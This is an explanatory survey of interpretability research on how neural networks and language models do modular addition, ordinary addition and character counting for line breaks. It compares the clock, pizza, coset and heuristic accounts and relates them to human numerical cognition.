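When the modulus is prime, all frequencies play the same role in the addition table, so something else must determine which ones a network uses. He et al. trace the choice to the random starting weights. In their main experiment, they trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons to add with modulus 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron's weights started as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with only one.

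Within a neuron, each frequency has a strength α in the input weights and a strength β in the output weights. It also has a shift in each, which says where the wave starts. The neuron works best when the output shift is twice the input shift, because shifting the waves for both inputs by some angle shifts the wave for their sum by double that angle. If D is the distance from this ideal, then early in training

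rate of change of α ≈ 2p × α × β × cos D

rate of change of β ≈ p × α² × cos D

where p is the modulus. Meanwhile D itself moves towards zero. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore grows faster, and the stronger it becomes, the faster it grows. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the starting weights are like tickets drawn before the race begins.

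A small head start is enough for one frequency to far outgrow another. If two perfectly aligned frequencies each have an α that is √2 times their β, and one starts 20% stronger, then according to these equations the weaker one will have grown less than sixfold by the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold. The gap widens only because the stronger one grows faster, since the two do not interfere with each other at this stage.

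The mathematics assumes small starting weights, neurons that square their inputs and training on the complete table. Squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here, because the trained ReLU network still got every sum right when He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value. Replacing ReLU with cubing, or with no nonlinear function, cut accuracy to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

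They also trained a network on three quarters of the table to see how this race relates to grokking. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron keep growing at different speeds, producing a distorted version of the wave solution that fits only the training sums. Weight decay then prunes the weaker frequencies. The same neurons first memorise and later generalise, which differs from the account in which two separate circuits compete for weight. The network first memorised sums whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 7 when 7 + 3 was included, and for a while it got the remaining training sums wrong.

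The lottery decides each neuron's frequency but not how many frequencies the network uses. Together, the 512 neurons still used all 11. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table use every frequency, as the margin theorem would suggest. Adding either a trainable embedding table or another layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why, so nobody has fully explained why Nanda and colleagues' transformer ended up with five.

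### The pizza algorithm

Networks that share the circle may still use it to compute in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add with modulus 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers the same weight and so cannot multiply them together. They concluded that the first used the clock algorithm and the second used a new one, which they named the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle.

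| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | On a circle | On a circle |
| Combine them | Add the two angles, by multiplying sines and cosines | Average the two points, by adding coordinates |
| Find the answer | Compare the new point with each candidate's position | Find which line through the centre the average lies on |
| Nonlinear step | Multiplication | Absolute value |

A 12-hour clock face shows why the averages work. The average of the points for 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the average for 1 and 5, though closer to the centre. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is 6 on the clock, and their average lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their averages lie on the line through 3 and 9. The averages of pairs that add up to 7 lie on another line, turned by 15°. Each answer has its own line, and the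 area around each line forms two opposite slices.

To find the line, the network has to treat opposite directions as the same, and an absolute value does that by discarding the sign. ReLU neurons can compute it easily, because the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At a single frequency, with w as before for the angle of one step, the algorithm gives each candidate c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

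The second factor alone is the clock's score. The first is the distance of the average from the centre. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are the points for 2 and 8, so both pairs have their average at the centre. The network therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs, although the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs still have very low scores.

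Zhong and colleagues tested their interpretation by restricting each network's embeddings to one circle at a time. With one circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way. With three circles, the constant-attention network got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in its single-circle logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

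Using more frequencies reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. He et al. calculated the logits for a network that squares its inputs and uses every frequency equally. For 3 + 5 with modulus 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units, and nearly every other candidate scores −1. But 6 and 10, the doubles of 3 and 5, score 4.75. The network still answers correctly, though by a smaller margin than a pure clock would.

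When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the attention between constant and ordinary, they found sharp transitions between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all. The researchers took this as evidence that small changes in design can produce quite different algorithms.

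### Does the clock occur at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject that conclusion. They argue that transformers with ordinary and with constant attention do almost the same thing, and that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Instead of single neurons, they studied all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together, looking at the numbers that enter the neurons before ReLU. Each of these inputs is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b:

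cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If the shifts φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the group of neurons holds only two independent quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's average (apart from a factor of two). If the shifts are unrelated, the group holds four quantities, the coordinates of both points, and the inputs trace out a doughnut-shaped surface. Neither case gives the single point at angle w(a + b) that the clock algorithm requires.

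They then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, two quantities explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and the two pictures looked nearly identical. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The doughnut appeared only in a network that received a and b side by side instead of combined.

This is strong evidence that the two designs begin in much the same way, but it does not settle what to call the result. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two attention heads multiplied waves of a by waves of b, which a pure pizza algorithm would not use, and the clock formula without the extra factor explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained with modulus 59, while Nanda and colleagues used 113. Real transformers may lie somewhere between a clock and a pizza,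 with attention supplying some of the multiplication and ReLU the rest.

### Rearranging objects: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If networks use related methods on both tasks, that would support universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on related tasks arrive at the same internal method.

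Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It relies on group representations, a mathematical term with a narrower meaning than "representation" usually has for neural networks. A group representation assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The algorithm has three steps:

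1. Look up the matrices of a and b.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix of the rearrangement that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is the score of c.

If c is right, it undoes the combination and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. The clock algorithm is a special case of this method for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

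On the five-object task, their main network used two group representations. The "sign" representation gives a rearrangement the number 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its diagonal sum is the number of objects that the candidate puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 2. Adding the sign with equal weight changes these scores to 5 and 1. The closest wrong candidates are then those with three objects out of place, which score 2, so the margin rises from 2 to 3, much as extra frequencies raise it in modular addition. Together, the two representations account for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits, and replacing the logits with this fit cut the test loss by 70%.

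Stander and colleagues (2024) interpreted similar networks differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained networks under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is a set of elements that share a certain property, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If b moves the first object to third place, and a then moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth place. A network can compute the answer by combining enough facts like this, without multiplying matrices.

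McCracken and colleagues treat this as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues' claim. But the two readings are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs, since a network that counts how many objects each candidate puts in the right place gives the same scores as one that multiplies the standard matrices. Examining the hidden layer does not easily settle the question either. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the matrix of the combined rearrangement from the activations, but one could also extract it from a list of coset memberships, because the standard matrix is essentially a table of which object goes where, written in other coordinates. To decide between the readings, one would have to show how the neurons compute that information from a and b.

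### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose that cosets are common to all these networks, including the clocks and pizzas. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 that appears in both. This works because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

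The theorem lets you split a large modular sum into smaller ones. To add 45 and 56 with modulus 91, first take their remainders on division by 7, which are 3 and 0 and add up to 3. On division by 13, the remainders are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The answer is 10, because it is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. Ordinary addition gives the same result, since 45 + 56 = 101, which is 91 + 10. A network can do this by placing the numbers on circles. At frequency 13, the 91 numbers fall on only seven points, one for each remainder on division by 7. At frequency 7, they fall on 13 points, one for each remainder on division by 13.

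A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, so every frequency up to 56 puts all the numbers on different points, though some points are close together. At frequency 14, as in the earlier example, a step of 8 goes almost exactly once round the circle (112/113 of a turn). Numbers that differ by 8, such as 32, 40 and 48, are therefore neighbours on that circle and get nearly the same score. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. At frequency 35, 32 and 48 lie almost opposite 40, so the two circles together separate numbers that are close together on the first.

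In the proposed template, a network uses several random frequencies, its neurons at each frequency respond to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network adds up the results. Only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. The researchers had expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. With modulus 66, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that don't give exact cosets. Neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved alike, which led the researchers to the approximate version.

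They also proved that about log n frequencies are enough for a modulus n. A wrong answer may lie close to the right one on one randomly chosen circle, but the chance that it does so on every circle shrinks exponentially as the network adds circles. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, six of the 56 available frequencies are enough with modulus 113, and 13 of 500,000 with a modulus of one million, for at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of its own score.

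The proof assumes that each neuron has a single frequency and that all frequencies count equally. It shows that a few frequencies suffice, but it doesn't show that training will stop at a few. In experiments, though, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks with embedding tables. Replacing first-layer neurons with sums of two waves did not reduce accuracy in networks with one to four layers, although the later layers of transformers required products as well.

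### When two networks have the same method

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections. Programmers can store the list of points waiting to be explored in different ways, which changes the compiled code but not the algorithm. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways to implement one algorithm.

The template makes predictions that could fail, so it is not so loose that any working network would fit it. Its prediction about the number of frequencies does fail for networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table, which use every frequency. The template's extension to other groups is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues studied only modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues' work for rearrangements, and tested none of the groups in between.

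The template also leaves out where a network is likely to go wrong. When restricted to one circle, a pizza network fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while a clock network does not. Marr recommended using this kind of evidence to tell algorithms apart. For predicting a network's errors, the clock and the pizza should therefore count as different methods, even if the template is all a researcher needs to know what to look for in a new network.

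Chughtai and colleagues make a similar distinction between strong universality, where all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits, and weak universality, where they share only the underlying principles. Their networks consistently used group representations, but which ones, how many and in what order varied with the random starting weights, so they conclude that the evidence favours weak universality. The same is true of addition, where a researcher who trained another network on Nanda and colleagues' task could expect it to use a few sharp frequencies but would have to examine the network to find out which ones.

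## How language models add numbers and count characters

Unlike the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, which learned only modular addition, a language model learns ordinary addition as a small part of learning to predict text. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 using the two parallel paths already mentioned, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. They found neither of the unremarkable methods they had considered, a huge memorised table of sums and the longhand procedure taught at school.

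### Two paths to 95

To trace the calculation, the researchers trained a second set of units to reproduce what Claude's MLP layers compute. Only a few of these units are active at a time, so each tends to stand for something recognisable, and the researchers treat the units as features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at the "=" on a grid. A diagonal band means the feature responds to sums of a certain size, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to certain last digits.

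On the path that estimates the sum's size, features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. A third path, of moderate precision, helps with this estimate. On the path that finds the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the results into 95.

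The combination works because 95, which is 3 away from 92, is the closest number ending in 5. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction and the answer will still be right. An estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85, making the answer wrong by 10.

The estimate also makes carrying unnecessary. Claude's last-digit path can ignore the 1 in 6 + 9 = 15, because the estimate already includes it. Both Claude's method and the school method rely on a memorised table for pairs of single digits.

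Features for pairs of endings provide a useful intermediate step, because a feature of this kind cannot go from two numbers to their sum in one step. It adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and becomes active if the total is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so together they add up to the same positive amount, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem, and a later layer can combine all the pairs that give the same result.

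The researchers tested the two paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the feature for a last digit weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the path for size mostly intact. Reversing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the paths are separate. The answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. But with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

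Claude uses the same features well outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely next number is 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, which would not happen if it were using a memorised list of sums or citations.

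### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how models represent numbers, then how they add them. They studied three open models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

When the researchers looked at GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360, they found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Among the numbers up to 99, the vectors also shifted steadily in one direction as the numbers grew. The researchers combined both patterns in one formula:

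vector of a = C × [a, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100]

Here T is the period, or how many numbers it takes to go round a circle once, and C is a matrix fitted to the model. The list in brackets has nine entries. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use "helix" for the version with four circles.

To add two numbers in this form, a model would add their positions on the line and their angles on each circle. The table gives the angles as fractions of a full turn:

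| Number | Line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 59 | 59 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 95 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the circle with period 10, turns of 0.6 and 0.9 add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the same point as half a turn, the position of every number ending in 5. The carried 1 corresponds to a full turn, so it doesn't change the position. The circle with period 100 shows roughly how large the sum is, but neighbouring numbers on it are only a hundredth of a turn apart, so the exact answer has to come from the circles with shorter periods. All four periods divide 100, so 42 and 142 fall at the same point on every circle, and only the line distinguishes them.

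The main causal test replaced activations. The researchers gave a model a sum such as 20 + 59, replaced its vector for 20 with the helix formula's version of 36, and measured how much the logit for 95 rose. They compared this with inserting the model's real vector for 36 and with two other approximations. One used the directions in which the vectors vary most, which researchers find with a standard method called principal component analysis (PCA). The other was a polynomial in a. In GPT-J, the largest increases at any layer were:

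| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real vector's effect. PCA did worse, even though it picks directions that capture as much of the variation as possible, so the helix seems to contain what the model uses. Removing the helix from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data.

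The helix works less well for division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. To solve that equation, a model only has to repeat a, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. GPT-J's vectors for numbers must therefore contain useful information that the formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helix through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, the nine-number helix of the sum did better in replacement tests than 27 directions chosen by PCA. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts, and replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of their performance.

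Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. The evidence is strong for the beginning and end of the process, where the numbers and then the sum lie on circles, but weaker for the step between. They suspect the model multiplies sines and cosines as the angle-addition identities require, but acknowledge that they could not isolate this computation. A pizza-like method could also produce a point for the sum, as could a memorised table that maps the final digits 6 and 9 to the point for 5. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix of the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because Llama's MLP layers work differently. They also point out that Gemma-2-9B, which processes a number one digit at a time, must need further steps to combine the digits.

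### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. Each heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and makes some answers more likely.

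Researchers found the arithmetic circuit by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output for a different problem. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. In each of those MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were important only for that operation.

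Nikankin and colleagues then looked at when each neuron is active and which answers it promotes. One neuron active for 226 − 68 = 158 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two input numbers and pass information to later layers. No single neuron has to identify the answer. If one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165, 158 is the only number that all three promote.

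To see how common such rules are, the researchers defined categories of rules based on activity patterns and assigned a neuron to a category if the prompts that activate it overlapped enough with those the rule covers. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They also removed the neurons for one rule at a time and compared the model's accuracy on problems the rule covers with its accuracy on others. They concluded from these tests that the combined rules explain most of the models' accuracy.

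Training also proceeds differently than in grokking. The heuristics appear throughout training and gradually approach their final form, but they already explain most of the model's arithmetic early on. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the level of detail, since the helix describes the neurons' inputs and the heuristics describe when the neurons become active. For example, a neuron might receive the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) from the circle with period 10 and become active when it exceeds 0.95. The wave equals 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.81 for all others, so an observer would call the neuron a rule for sums ending in 5. A second neuron that receives cos(2π(a + b − 92)/100) with the same threshold is active for sums from 87 to 97 and from 187 to 197, so an observer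 would call it a rule for the range of the result. Both neurons are active for sums of 95 and 195, and the helix's linear component can rule out 195.

Claude's two paths fit both descriptions. The path for the last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the path for size corresponds to the line and the largest circle. Anthropic's researchers see their results as broadly consistent with the heuristics account and as a version of the clock method with high and low precision. But some of Claude's features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, and no short list of circles would produce them.

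The accounts disagree about whether the parts form one general procedure. Adding angles works equally well for small and large numbers, whereas a collection of rules can have gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three models they studied make more errors with larger numbers. That fits a collection of rules better than a perfect clock, although a clock with a noisy line could fail in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

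### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. Language models represent the months on a circle with 12 positions, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't find the answer by turning that circle halfway round.

The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that holds one quantity, such as the starting month. If the directions hold the starting month, copying the activations along them from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting point and the number of steps. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80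 percentage points, but the researchers could now swap the result. The MLP in layer 18 therefore appears to do the addition. The result did not lie on a circle of months or weekdays until layers 22 to 25.

Swapping results between different kinds of problems provides stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Conversely, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Results of 9 and 21 both mean September, but they produced different numbers when copied, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month from 1 to 12. In more than 60% of these swaps, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Errors of 100 are expected from circles whose periods all divide 100.

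The swaps also help to explain the model's mistakes. When it got a question about months wrong, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. For "twenty months after October", for example, it reached 30 but failed to convert that into June. Adding first and wrapping round afterwards is closer to how most people would do modular addition than to the clock algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, that the model uses to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the coordinates of the sum on a circle with a different period. One can describe each neuron as a heuristic, a rule that applies to certain sums, so in this layer the heuristics and the circles are two descriptions of the same neurons.

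The agreement may not extend to the rest of the model. The researchers could also change the model's answers by moving the sum along the circles directly, but they had to make the inserted values ten times larger than normal. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override what later layers do. The result also comes from one model, and models that read numbers digit by digit could work differently.

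### Counting characters on a curve

In an addition problem, the numbers are given in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, studies a task in which the model has to work out the numbers itself. Many emails, program files and old documents have lines of limited width. In such text, Claude 3.5 Haiku must predict a newline, the token that ends a line, whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but Claude receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths.

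Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with a text in lines of at most 50 characters. The last line ends with "also called" and has 42 characters so far, so eight remain. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. The model therefore has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, work out how much space remains, and check whether a word it has not yet written will fit.

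To study each step, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped the text again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude adapted to every width and usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

The researchers found ten features that respond to the number of characters in the current line, each to a different range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They are somewhat similar to place cells in the brain, which respond to an animal's location. The researchers then averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve, or manifold.

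A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps nearby character counts similar and distant ones distinct. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Packing so many points into six dimensions also makes some distant counts slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this effect by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

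The curve is closely related to the waves in arithmetic. If an ideal circle of points, each similar only to its neighbours, is reduced to the few dimensions that preserve most of this similarity, the remaining coordinates are sines and cosines. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Claude's curve than the best possible set of directions does.

Claude builds the curve from several rough estimates. In the first layer, each of the important attention heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the newline, the head writes a low estimate based on an average token length of about four characters. Once the newline is out of range, it writes a higher one. It also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the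 outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%. The method resembles the heuristics in arithmetic because each part follows a crude rule and adding the parts gives a precise result.

### Finding the end of the line

Each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, using a curve similar to the one for the character count. Claude compares the width with the count using attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads. A boundary head's score depends on how well the query from the current token matches the key from an earlier newline. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so each count best matches a slightly larger width.

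A single circle can illustrate this. If a full turn covers N characters and w = 2π/N, a count i sits at the angle wi and a width k at the angle wk. Rotating the count by wε, where ε is a fixed offset, gives the score

cos(w(i + ε − k))

which is highest when k − i = ε, meaning that exactly ε characters remain. With an offset of 8, the head responds most strongly after 42 characters of a 50-character line or 72 characters of an 80-character line. The clock algorithm scores candidate answers with the same kind of formula. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, the score would be proportional to their product, which simply grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

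One attention head is not enough to measure the remaining space, because it can give similar outputs for different amounts. For example, one boundary head barely distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17. Claude therefore uses several heads with different offsets, typically about three in a layer. One head's output changes a lot where another's changes little, so their sum differs for each amount of remaining space. Two directions account for 92% of the variance in this sum.

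Near the end of the model, Claude combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word, representing the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. If it added them along the same direction, 8 remaining characters and a word of 4 would give the same result as 4 remaining characters and a word of 8, although only the first word fits. With perpendicular directions, the two cases are distinct points, (8, 4) and (4, 8). A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that do not.

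Gurnee and colleagues used average activations to place such a boundary, then tested it on real text. The boundary would rank a position where a line should end above one where it should not about 91% of the time. Some errors come from the simplified boundary and others from Claude's wrong predictions of the next word. The boundary also doesn't cover words made of several tokens, and the researchers did not work out how Claude combines earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

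### Changing the count and fooling the model

To test whether Claude uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. This made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count directly in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Claude predicted a newline. A similar replacement in the two dimensions that represent remaining space also changed the prediction. The model therefore treats a position on the curve as a particular number of characters.

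The researchers also used their account to find inputs that fool the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place from which it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Claude's newline prediction failed.

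To test whether any inserted characters would confuse the model, the researchers tried 180 pairs. Claude originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79, and the newline remained its top prediction after most insertions. A few pairs disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>" and "||", and most of these are common in code or separate one piece of text from another. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Claude directly which of two lines was shorter. They compare it to optical illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, but do not claim that the causes are the same.

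Many language models can break lines. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found line breaking among the main skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million weights. They also published graphs of the features that two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, use on a line-breaking prompt. Other researchers can look for the same steps in these graphs, but a graph for a single prompt does not establish that those models count along a similar curve or rotate it to find the end of the line.

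## How these methods compare with the brain's

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying a 1, and it counts the characters in a line with features that resemble certain cells in an animal's brain. It is hard to tell whether such methods differ from the brain's, because there is much less evidence about how brains work. Researchers can read and change every number inside a network, but in people they can usually record single neurons only in patients whose doctors have implanted electrodes, and then only a tiny fraction of the cells.

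### What people do when they add

Adults answer most single-digit sums from memory. In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition* (1996), LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz asked adults how they had solved each problem, and the adults reported remembering the answer about 70% of the time. Otherwise they counted up or rearranged the problem, for example by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. The column procedure taught at school uses the same remembered sums to add longer numbers.

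Mistakes are good evidence that people follow such procedures. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) showed that many of children's wrong answers come from carefully following a slightly wrong procedure. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 35 for 42 − 17, because 4 − 1 = 3 and 7 − 2 = 5.

People also have a sense of rough size, which can survive when exact arithmetic fails. *Two Mental Calculation Systems* (Dehaene and Cohen, 1991) describes a patient with brain damage who could reject 2 + 2 = 9 but not 2 + 2 = 5. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages. In the other language, people were slower to give exact answers but no slower to pick the closest approximate one.

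Claude's split between rough size and exact last digit therefore has a counterpart in people, and Claude's method looks stranger than it is when compared only with the column procedure. But these experiments do not show that people combine the two as Claude does, using the estimate to determine the tens digit.

Errors could help show whether people and models add in the same way. Someone adding in columns who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and Claude might give the same answer if its estimate came out below 90. In 32 + 45 there is no carry to forget, but a poor estimate could still turn 77 into 67 or 87. Comparing how often people and models are off by ten on sums with and without a carry would reveal more than comparing their correct answers.

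### Neurons tuned to number

Some neurons respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from monkeys that had learned to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. A neuron that preferred four dots also responded to three and five, though less strongly. The range of numbers a neuron responded to widened roughly in proportion to its preferred number. Behaviour follows the same rule. Telling 8 dots from 10 is about as hard as telling 4 from 5, because the ratio is the same.

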